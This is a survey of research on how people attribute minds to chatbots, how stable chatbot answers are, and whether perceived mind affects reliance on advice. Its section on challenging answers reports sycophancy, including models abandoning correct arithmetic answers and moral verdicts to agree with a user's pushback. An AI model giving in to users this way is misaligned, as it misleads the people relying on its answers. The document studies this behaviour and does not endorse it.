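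Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, seem at first to contradict this. They edited published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films, into two versions each. In one version, a sentence said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". In the other, it said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages in one of the versions. The final sample was 815 people, including a comparison group that read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI.

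Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A factor of 10 in favour of "no effect" means the data are ten times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it does. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect and one was inconclusive. For the articles on language models alone, seven favoured no effect, five were inconclusive and one gave weak evidence of an effect. The method did detect a change of opinion in the group that read the warnings, where the Bayes factor for a change in views of AI's impact on society was about 147,000.

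The two results may differ partly because they concern different things. Hou and colleagues asked who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace doctors and teachers, and whether safety testing works. People could come to attribute more thought to a chatbot without changing their opinion on any of these. That can't explain everything, because Hou and colleagues also had participants describe a picture of someone talking with a chatbot, and counted the humanlike expressions they used. This measure is closer to mind attribution, and for the language model articles, the data were about 18 times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had one.

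A second difference probably matters more. Chen and colleagues' videos made different claims from one another, and the companion video told viewers that a language model is something like a friend, while Hou and colleagues kept the claims the same and changed only the words. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) helps separate the two explanations because it changed the wording and measured mind attribution directly. Stone gave 529 people news stories that used either humanlike or computational metaphors and found no effect on the mental capacities they ascribed to language models. This is a conference poster with few published details, but it suggests that Hou and colleagues would have found little effect even if they had measured mind attribution.

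Consistent with Chen and colleagues, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) found that prompting people to think of AI as autonomous or sentient made them see more of a mind in an individual AI. People's beliefs seem to respond to what they are told a chatbot is, and hardly at all to whether a passage says "the model thinks" or "the model computes". Readers have seen phrases like "the model thinks" so often that a few more pages of them may have no effect. Hou and colleagues caution that years of such language could still have an effect that can't be detected in a single session.

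The effect of wording on trust seems to be small too. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional AI products, one described in humanlike terms and the other not. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the humanlike description. But in the first of the two studies, when the choice was about personal trust, people picked products described as knowing, believing or deciding things about 57% of the time. Inie and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the combination of product and wording.

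### Which users see a mind?

Researchers can change a chatbot's voice or description, but they can't randomly assign personalities to people. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, therefore used language models in place of people. They ran 23,400 conversations of up to ten exchanges, with one model playing the user and another the assistant. Each simulated user was an ordinary person with a reason for chatting, and most were also given a two- or three-sentence description of one of 13 characteristics. The results show how a model acts when instructed to play an outgoing or an anxious person, so they are hypotheses about how real people behave.

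Yan and colleagues measured the share of a user's messages that treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by asking "What do you think?" or confiding a secret. Attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about rejection by people one is close to, raised this share by 13.4 percentage points compared with a user with no special characteristic. Extraversion raised it by 12.1 points, an unmet need for social contact by 10.2, openness by 8.5, and a wish to understand and predict things by 7.6. The results for social contact and the wish to understand agree with Epley and colleagues' theory. Low knowledge of AI had a smaller effect.

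The effects of attachment anxiety and extraversion come partly from how Yan and colleagues defined attribution, which included asking for the assistant's view. A person can ask "What do you think?" out of habit, and outgoing people presumably ask it more. When Yan and colleagues left out messages with such requests, the effects fell by about half.

The results also depended heavily on which model played the user. Attachment anxiety raised attribution by 24.0 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user but by only 1.6 points when GPT-6.1 Sol did. No characteristic had a reliable effect with all four user models, so the ranking of traits could easily be different in people.

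Studies of people give mixed results. In experiments for the thesis *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs found that loneliness predicted how much experience people attributed to language models, depending on their prior exposure, but not how much agency. This partly supports the result for social contact. Yan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mara and colleagues in which knowledge of AI predicted anthropomorphism better than personality did, with more knowledgeable people anthropomorphising less, whereas personality mattered more than knowledge in the simulation. But in Kang and colleagues' survey, people who knew more about language models were more likely to think that Claude was conscious (a correlation of 0.34). These studies measured different things, but it is still unclear whether learning about AI makes people see less of a mind in it.

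In some conversations, Yan and colleagues also gave the assistant five facts about the user, as if it remembered them from earlier sessions, without telling the simulated user. This memory raised attribution by 3.2 points on average, mainly with two of the four user models. The users simulated by those two models often asked how the assistant knew the facts, which counts as attributing a mind because it treats the assistant as knowing something. Without such questions, the increase was 1.8 points. So part of the effect came from surprise at an unexplained fact, and a person who had switched on a chatbot's memory feature might not be surprised.

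The assistant's style had almost no effect on how often users treated it as having a mind. An assistant instructed to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and putting their comfort first, presented itself as having a mind 15.2 points more often than a neutral one did, but users treated it as having a mind only 1.0 point more often, which could be chance. Users seemed to influence the assistant more than it influenced them. After a user's message treated it as having a mind, the assistant was 10.9 points more likely to present itself as having one. After the assistant presented itself that way, users were only 2.1 points more likely to treat it as having a mind. Part of the larger effect arises because a question like "What do you think?" invites a reply that begins "I think". Even so, users may draw out some of the humanlike wording that they then take as a sign of a mind.

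The finding on style is the least likely to carry over to people. Yan and colleagues cite a study by Cohen and colleagues (2026), which ran similar conversations with simulated and real users and found that the AI's characteristics mattered much more to the real ones. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, in which 1,101 people responded to how humanlike a chatbot was, also suggests that people are more sensitive to a chatbot's style than simulated users are.

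## Do chatbots hold positions stable enough to be relied on?

Some users expect a chatbot to give the same answer next week, and they may be right. Researchers have tested how stable answers are by repeating a question word for word, rewording it, challenging the answer without offering new evidence, or changing the model's role or system prompt. A model that does well on one of these tests can do badly on another, and the results also depend heavily on the subject of the question.

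### Repeating the question

Two people who ask the same question can get different answers by chance. Suppose a model answers that a medicine is safe with alcohol with probability *p*, and otherwise answers that it isn't. Two independent runs agree if both answers are "safe", which has probability *p*², or if both are "not safe", which has probability (1 − *p*)². So

Pr(two runs agree) = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

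If a chatbot gives one answer to a question 80% of the time and the opposite answer 20% of the time, two users who each ask once would get the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). They would get contradictory answers the other 32% of the time. But each user sees only one answer, which may sound like a firm view. Asking again is a weak check, because even three runs would all agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³).

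An average over many questions can also mislead, because different patterns of consistency can produce the same figure. Two runs would agree 90% of the time if a model leaned about 95:5 on every question, or if it always gave the same answer to four questions in five and chose between two answers with equal probability on the fifth.

Real models look more like the second case. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge 240 short moral stories 21 times each. Each story was narrated by the person whose actions were being judged. For the three models that later proved easiest to sway, all 21 verdicts matched on between 175 and 223 of the stories and varied on the rest. Huang and Zhang note that even when all 21 verdicts match, the model could still have up to a 13% chance of giving the other verdict.

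In a larger study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four models judged 2,939 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model judged each conflict three times, choosing among five verdicts such as "self at fault" and "no one at fault". GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 86.6%.

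Small models are much less consistent. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) tested models by asking them each multiple-choice question ten times, including some medical questions. Small models typically answered only 50 to 80% of the questions consistently, while medium-sized ones seemed to do much better.

Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly mostly measures how much chance affects its answers. Developers can make those answers match almost perfectly by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely next word. A model that would have answered "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time then answers "yes" every time, although its underlying probabilities haven't changed. A model can therefore give consistent answers without having anything like a settled view.

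### Rewording the question

Researchers have doubted whether models' answers stay the same when questions are reworded since the first attempts to give models political questionnaires. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) summarises this work. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues found that models' answers to the Political Compass Test, a set of statements to agree or disagree with, depended on how the researchers told them to stick to the multiple-choice options. The same year, Ceron and colleagues found that larger models' answers were more consistent under rewording than smaller models' answers, but still changed.

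Even the layout of a question can change a chatbot's answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of 2024 180 questions from international opinion surveys, with the temperature at zero. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the original surveys, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

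Models, at least strong ones, answer more consistently when a question has a right answer. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini gave nearly unanimous answers to rephrased yes-or-no questions, while the weaker Llama 3.1's answers were closer to an even split. But *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared six wordings of each multiple-choice question and found that only a minority of models consistently gave the same answer.

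Chatbots' moral verdicts change more often when a conflict is retold from another point of view than when minor details are changed. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed a sentence or altered an irrelevant detail such as the weather, 7.5% of verdicts changed, no more than the 8.3% that changed when they repeated the same question. When they retold the conflict from another point of view, for instance in the third person, 24.3% changed, even though the retellings in a sample they checked preserved the core conflict. A person might also judge a confession differently from a report about a stranger, so not every one of these changes is a fault.

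The form of the answer had a larger effect. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and letting the model reply freely changed 55%. Models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a verdict, but in only 9.2% when they could reply freely. The 55% is probably too high, because another model sorted the free replies into the five verdicts, and two people who tried the same task agreed only 66% of the time. But sorting errors can hardly explain such a large drop in blame. People normally ask a chatbot for advice, not a label, so they are likely to get a gentler judgement than researchers usually record.

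*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test for politics, covering nine models, including GPT-5, and 24 disputed issues. It established each model's stance from three wordings of a direct question, then tested whether the stance changed when the question was reversed, translated (for most issues), or accompanied by an opposing argument or by arguments for both sides. The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue.

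Alali and colleagues describe the models' stances as substantially consistent, but 45% of them changed at least once. The models also differed widely. Mistral-7B, a small model, changed its stance on 19 of the 24 issues, while Grok-3-mini did so on five. The researchers used a high temperature of 0.9, so some stances might have changed even if the question had been repeated word for word.

Translating the question produced some of the clearest reversals. In the dispute over the Aegean islands, GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece when asked in Greek and Türkiye when asked in Turkish. A Greek user and a Turkish user could each conclude that the chatbot supported their country.

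A model's general leaning can be steadier than its individual answers. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that smaller models sometimes switched their vote on a motion when researchers reworded the instructions, but their overall political profile stayed the same. Users may therefore correctly notice a chatbot's leaning and still be unable to predict its next answer.

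### Challenging the answer

Sycophancy becomes a problem when a user objects to an answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) recounts two findings from 2023. Laban and colleagues showed that simply asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was common across commercial assistants and traced it partly to training on human ratings, because people tend to reward answers that agree with them.

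Such studies usually report a flip rate, the share of answers that change after an objection. But a model might have changed its answer anyway, by chance. Huang and Zhang therefore replayed each conversation twice. Both versions contained the question, the model's own earlier answer and a request to answer again, but only one contained a line of pushback from the user. They defined the effect of that line as

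Δ = (share of answers that change with the line) − (share that change without it),

averaged over all the questions. Some lines asserted the opposite verdict, and others questioned the answer without proposing another. The table gives Δ on the moral stories, in percentage points, for four of the eleven models.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User tentatively disputes the answer |
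|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, susceptibility to an opposing opinion had almost no correlation with susceptibility to a bare challenge (−0.01 on average). So a chatbot that keeps its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may still change it when a user says "I think it's fine". The correlation was higher when models had to answer yes or no, so the result depends partly on the answer format.

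Pushback had by far the most effect on stories where a model's 21 verdicts had already been divided. When the user gave an opposing opinion, the effect was about 40 points larger on these stories than on those where all 21 verdicts had matched. On the divided stories, the user's opinion may be moving the model between verdicts it already gave more than overturning a stable view.

Even unanimous verdicts could change. In one story, the narrator cleans an open wound by pouring water on it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged this acceptable 21 times out of 21, then judged it wrong after a single line of disagreement. Claude Opus 5 did not change its verdicts under either kind of pushback, even on stories where its verdicts were divided, so language models evidently don't have to give way to users.

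Moral stories have no answer key, so a changed verdict can't be scored as better or worse. Huang and Zhang also tested six of the models on arithmetic, where changed answers can be scored. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation in writing, and it abandoned wrong answers far more often than correct ones. When the user stated an opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 instead abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. Of its replies to that opinion that contained no written working, 98% switched to the user's side. A single flip rate would count both models as unstable and miss that Sonnet was correcting itself while Haiku was giving in to the user.

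The subject matters too. GPT-5 mini, the model that an opposing opinion moved most on the moral stories, barely moved on arithmetic.

Tran tested the effect of objecting to an answer separately from the effect of suggesting another one, using mostly small models and short factual questions. Telling a model that it was wrong made correct answers less stable but rarely led it to correct wrong ones. Suggesting a specific answer had a much larger effect, whether that answer was true or false. These models seem to have treated the user's suggestion as information, which is sensible when the user knows the answer but harmful when the user is guessing.

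These challenges were short, and none gave much of a reason. Alali and colleagues' opposing arguments were also only a sentence or so, but they included a reason. These arguments reversed Mistral-7B's stance on 14 of the 24 issues and GPT-5's on three. GPT-5 first answered that a desire for democracy was the main cause of the Arab Spring, then answered that it was not after a brief counterargument.

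### Changing the role or the system prompt

There is less evidence on roles and system prompts, especially for recent models. Khan and colleagues told their five models to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and to compare job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The role clearly shifted preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions and had no detectable effect on the others. They picked these roles on the assumption that all three should agree on what makes a good letter, though a manager and an applicant arguably want different things from one.

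van Nuenen and Sachdeva made a change that is harder to justify as a reason for a new verdict. They moved their instructions from the user's message to the system prompt without altering a word, and 22.5% of verdicts changed. GPT-4.1 had been the most consistent of the four models when they repeated the question, but it now changed 39% of its verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 11%. Consistency on repetition is therefore a poor guide to what happens when the same model runs inside a different product.

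Zhou and Ackerman (2026) provide indirect evidence for 2026 models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They told each of seven models that it was either "world-class" or "skilled" at a writing task. Judges who did not know which description the model had been given preferred the "world-class" version 61.2% of the time. Role descriptions therefore still affect what models write, although this experiment measured quality rather than opinions.

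*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists personas, the user's identity and the model's version among the factors that researchers have found to shift chatbots' political answers. But the answers don't always change between versions. When asked directly, GPT-4o and GPT-5 took the same side on all 24 of Alali and colleagues' issues.

### Do models have coherent values?

Stability in a fuller sense would mean that a model's answers fit together. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that language models increasingly meet this standard as they grow. They took 500 possible outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a fall in global poverty, and repeatedly made 23 models choose between two of them. They then supposed that each outcome has a value for the model that varies around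 an average μ with variance σ², so that

Pr(choose *x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If one set of values predicts nearly all of a model's choices, the choices are coherent. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Circular preferences, like preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, fell below 1% in the largest models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the ranking of outcomes stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

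Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Khan and colleagues objected that the method forces a choice. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries on a four-point scale with no middle option, and it again favoured some countries. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time.

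This doesn't refute the original finding. People who say they don't mind whether they have tea or coffee may still take tea whenever they have to pick. Mazeika and colleagues had themselves noted that a model might deny such a preference if asked outright. A forced choice can reveal a consistent tendency, but not whether the model would express it when it had another option. Adding a neutral option tests that, though it can't show whether a neutral answer reflects real indifference or training to treat all lives as equal.

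Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the results, because models can be sensitive to order. This is a reasonable way to find an underlying tendency, but a user gets one answer to a question in one order, which may differ from that tendency.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test. They took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model should choose a more desirable version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a less desirable one. It passed the test for a given outcome and alternative only if how often it chose the outcome never fell from one version to the next.

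Without reasoning, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. When the models reasoned before answering, the rates rose to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. The test is strict, since one slight dip among seven versions counts as a failure. But even with reasoning, the largest model failed about four times in ten and did worse than the middle one. This is evidence against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale, although three models from one family span a much narrower range than the 23 models in the original study.

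Reasoning may not help on other tests. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tried four reasoning models on the Reddit conflicts, and 19.4% of verdicts still changed with the format of the question.

Even coherent preferences may not influence much else a model does. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted values predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. When the model ranked that outcome highly, judges preferred its text only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Texts written under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time.

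This is good evidence that the rankings don't act as incentives for better writing, though they may still have some influence. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations. So the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Strong models' choices do show a real order, but it depends on the form of the question and doesn't reliably predict what the models will do in a different kind of task.

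### Whether a stable pattern is a belief

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot could believe anything, however consistent its answers were. Shevlin compares three views. On the "mindless machines" view, saying that a chatbot believes something is false and inappropriate. On the "mere roleplay" view, it is false but useful. On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, which Shevlin finds the most promising, some chatbots may have beliefs and desires in a limited sense.

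Shanahan and colleagues, who proposed the idea of role-play, suggest that we attribute beliefs to a chatbot only ironically, in Shevlin's sense, as we do to a character in a play. They recommend this as a way of thinking and make no strong claim about what underlies the chatbot's behavior. The role-play idea fits the evidence on system prompts well, because we should expect a model given a new role to answer differently.

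Shevlin has two objections to the stronger claim that chatbots do nothing but role-play. The first is practical. Readers easily remember that a character in a novel isn't real, but companies design chatbots with first-person language and emotional phrasing that make it hard to keep the same distance from a chatbot. The second is that we can predict a character on stage because an actor with real beliefs and intentions is performing it. If a chatbot has no beliefs at all, something else has to explain why treating it as if it had beliefs helps us predict what it does.

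A defender can answer that the training text explains it. Shevlin compares this to a parlour game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it, and together they produce a readable story that nobody planned. Shevlin thinks the comparison suits early models better than current assistants, which keep to one character while taking in new information and using tools.

Others hold that successful prediction justifies ascribing a belief. In later work, Dennett argued that the intentional stance succeeds because it picks out real patterns in behaviour that an observer who refused to talk of beliefs would miss. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that a belief is a structure inside the system that helps cause its behaviour, so a machine could act exactly as if it believed something and have no beliefs. Experiments that only record a chatbot's answers can't settle this disagreement.

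Shevlin proposes treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how far a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other information. Human beliefs already vary in this way; a religious conviction has little in common psychologically with a belief about where one left one's glasses. This approach makes the experiments on stability more useful, because they can support different conclusions for different subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes closer to holding a belief when it recalculates a sum and corrects itself than GPT-4.1 does when it changes a moral verdict because the same instructions have moved to the system prompt.

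### Which answers are stable, and whether they are true

Chatbots' answers are most stable on plain facts. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), researchers asked DeepSeek the same 44 questions about one scientific paper in eight separate conversations and scored the similarity of the answers, with 1 meaning identical. Answers to factual questions, such as those about the paper's publication reference, scored 0.921, while answers to questions that asked for a justification scored 0.551. Two explanations can use different words and still agree, so the lower score probably exaggerates the inconsistency.

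Chatbots' moral verdicts are fairly stable when one side is plainly to blame. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, verdicts that blamed the other person changed 8.9% of the time when the researchers altered the story, while verdicts of "no one at fault" changed 54.0% of the time.

The stability of chatbots' political answers also depends on the question. Alali and colleagues tested nine models, and none changed its stance on whether the 2017 blockade of Qatar was justified, whatever the researchers did. But eight contradicted themselves across three wordings of the same question about the Kashmir dispute. A chatbot will probably be consistent about whether a medicine's leaflet warns against alcohol, but less consistent about whether having one drink at a wedding while taking it is worth the risk.

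A stable answer can still be wrong. DeepSeek answered that China's position in the South China Sea is justified, and GPT-5 answered that it isn't. Neither changed its stance under any of Alali and colleagues' methods, so at least one must be wrong. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) shows the same problem with factual questions, using a professional exam in project management. Each model's total score varied by at most 1.6 percentage points over five attempts, but a model could misread the same kind of question every time.

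Tran tested errors of this sort using 81 answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that were wrong and stayed wrong when the user asked once more. Asking repeatedly in the same conversation corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected 75 to 95%, depending on the phrasing, but a user who already knew the answer would not have needed to ask. Repeating a question can expose chance errors but will usually miss errors the model has learned.

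## Do users who see a mind in a chatbot follow its advice more?

A common worry is that people who see a mind in a chatbot will rely on it too much. Reliance means acting on a chatbot's answer, and researchers usually measure it by checking whether a person's final answer matches the chatbot's. The most direct test is a 2024 experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, in which 410 US adults rated ChatGPT's mental capacities and took a quiz with its supposed help.

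The quiz had 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After answering each one, participants saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier. It was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers (62.7%). It differed from the participant's first answer on 38.6% of the questions, and participants switched to it on 58.3% of those.

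Participants who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often. Among those who thought it had little capacity for feelings such as fear or hope, an intelligence rating 10 points higher on the 100-point scale went with about 3 percentage points more switching. Participants who thought it more capable of such feelings switched slightly less, but this link was weaker than the one with intelligence. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional adviser to be volatile or biased.

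People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious did not follow its advice more. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and the data were roughly 50 times as likely under no correlation as under a positive one.

The intelligence rating included knowing, and someone who thinks ChatGPT knows a lot has an obvious reason to trust what it says about populations. One could call this seeing a mind in ChatGPT, but it is also an ordinary judgement of competence, like one people might make about a reference book.

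The study was also correlational. Colombatto and colleagues did not change what anyone believed about ChatGPT, so some other difference between participants could explain the correlations. For example, people who used social AI apps such as Replika more often attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and also took less of its advice. Whatever draws people to those apps may account for part of the negative correlations.

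Participants whose adviser was more accurate were no more willing to switch (a correlation of 0.06), and switching did not decline as the quiz went on. Participants were not told which country was right, so they had little chance to learn how good the advice was, and their behavior may not reflect blind faith.

The quiz also doesn't show that anyone relied on ChatGPT too much. Each question had two possible answers, so when a participant and ChatGPT disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Because they were about equally accurate, switching to ChatGPT's answer was about as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one, and accuracy stayed almost unchanged at 63.1%. The experiment measured how willing people were to defer to ChatGPT when doing so had little effect on their accuracy.

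### Stated trust and behaviour

When Colombatto and colleagues asked people how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice in general, those who thought it more conscious reported more trust (a correlation of 0.25). Without the quiz, these answers would have suggested that seeing consciousness in a chatbot leads people to rely on it.

Someone can think highly of ChatGPT and still keep their own answer to a quiz question, but participants' ratings of their trust in its advice on the quiz itself correlated at 0.58 with how often they had switched answers. They gave these ratings after the quiz, so they may partly have been describing what they had just done. Consciousness ratings were only weakly correlated with this more specific kind of trust (0.11).

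This pattern appeared before ChatGPT, in a 2019 study by Kulms and Kopp that Colombatto and colleagues cite. Making a computer agent more humanlike had a larger effect on how much people said they trusted it than on how they acted, which depended more on how accurate its advice was.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found a similar gap with a modern chatbot. Participants made a donation decision with money at stake after getting advice from a language model, from another person or from nobody. They preferred the model's advice to the person's, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Since human advice made no difference either, this may just be a decision that advice rarely changes. The experiment still shows that people can like an adviser without its advice changing what they do.

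Two meta-analyses seem to disagree about trust. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao) combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between trust and humanlike features (appearance, movement, personality and voice). *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) instead compared how people treat machine and human partners that perform equally well, using 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024.

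People saw the machines as less competent, less likeable and much less capable of acting intentionally. Yet their behavioural trust, such as relying on the partner or taking a risk on it, did not differ, and the statistical support for this was strong. For stated trust, the evidence was ambiguous and results varied greatly between studies.

The two analyses are compatible, because one compares more and less humanlike machines while the other compares machines with people. But the second counts against the idea that attributing more of a mind always leads to more reliance, since a human partner is the clearest case of something with a mind and people did not rely on human partners more. It also counts slightly against the idea that perceived competence drives reliance, since people rated the machines as less competent but relied on them just as much. However, the studies that measured competence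 were not always the ones that measured behaviour, and many of the machines were far simpler than today's chatbots.

### Making a chatbot more humanlike

Experiments that change the chatbot can avoid the problem of correlation. In the second study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil chatted with one of four versions of GPT-4o. The researchers independently varied the chatbot's design and its sociability. The chatbot with the more humanlike design had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies, while the other had a robot emoji and a neutral, steady style. The more sociable chatbot showed warmth and empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's manner, while the other kept to facts and the task.

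The chatbot's average rating for being humanlike was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale when it had both sets of humanlike features than when it had neither. Each set alone raised the rating by about half as much. But ratings of the chatbot's intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly.

Participants then played a trust game. Each received 100 points, worth real money, and chose a number *x* to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how many points *y* to send back, from none to all 3*x*. The participant ended up with

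(100 − *x*) + *y*.

Sending points therefore pays off only if the chatbot returns more than it was sent, and *x* serves as a measure of trust.

People sent practically the same amount to the most and the least humanlike versions, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. Further tests ruled out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. People did not report more trust overall either. They did send more messages to the most humanlike version, so they had evidently not ignored the redesign.

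This fits well with the results of the population quiz. Humanlike design changed how much the chatbot seemed like a person but not how intelligent it seemed, and perceived intelligence was what was associated with following advice. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues give much the same explanation for their result.

But a trust game is a poor model of taking advice. The researchers told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, so participants had to judge whether it would share. They might even have had reason to send less to a chatbot that seemed cleverer. A user who asks about a medicine mostly wants to know whether the answer is correct.

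The lack of an overall effect could also hide opposite effects in different countries. In Brazil, humanlike design raised stated trust, while in Japan the version with humanlike design but low sociability lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rightly present these results as exploratory. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but not a smaller one. They also made 108 estimates, one for each combination of three versions, six outcomes and six countries. Even if the design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would probably look significant by chance. They had written an analysis plan in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload error.

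### Changing what people believe about chatbots

Chen and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of attributed intelligence, because their companion video raised ratings of language models' cognitive capacities by about half a point out of seven. In their August 2025 task, 604 people answered factual questions with help from a made-up chatbot. Participants who had watched the companion video agreed with the chatbot 76.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% to 75.8% in the other groups, and the differences were not significant.

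In the same study, people who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with the chatbot more, while attributing emotional capacities made no detectable difference. Attribution of cognitive capacities rose after the video, but reliance on the chatbot did not clearly rise.

A rough calculation shows that these findings need not conflict. In Chen and colleagues' model, each extra point of attributed cognitive capacity multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 1.18. If that link were entirely causal, a half-point rise would increase agreement from about 75% to between 76% and 77%, which is what the companion group showed. A study of this size can't distinguish such a small effect from none. So beliefs about a chatbot's intelligence may well affect reliance, but a five-minute video doesn't change those beliefs enough to change reliance much.

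### Trust that survives errors

Humanlike features might matter more after something goes wrong than at the start. The classic evidence predates large language models. In three experiments, de Visser and colleagues (*Almost human*, 2016) gave people advice from a computer, an on-screen character or a human, and gradually made the advice less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike advisers fell less, especially when participants were more uncertain.

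The differences between the advisers largely disappeared when they also tried to repair trust, as a person might after making a mistake. Even a chatbot with no name or face converses fluently and usually apologises when a user points out an error, so adding a name and a face may do little more to protect it from a loss of trust. This inference comes from old experiments with much simpler systems and needs testing.

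Later work suggests that superficial humanlike features are often not enough. Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley report in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness* that such features did not make an automated agent seem human or improve trust in it.

*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* tested whether humanlike features help only when they carry useful information. Participants identified ships through a simulated periscope, in better or worse visibility, with advice from an automated system. Useful communication helped them match their trust to the system's reliability, but superficial humanlike features did not. The paper also discusses an earlier study of a partly self-driving car, in which a shrugging cartoon character showed when the system was uncertain. People who saw the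 character adjusted their trust more appropriately. On this account, the shrug helped because it signaled that an error was likely, and a plain warning could have done the same.

### Why "anthropomorphism causes overreliance" is too coarse

The claim that humanlike chatbots lead to overreliance depends on four steps. The humanlike design has to make people see more of a mind in the chatbot, this has to make them trust it more, the trust has to change what they do, and they have to accept answers they should have rejected. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that a more humanlike chatbot made people see more of a mind in it but did not make them trust it more. In the population quiz, people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted it more but did not follow its advice more.

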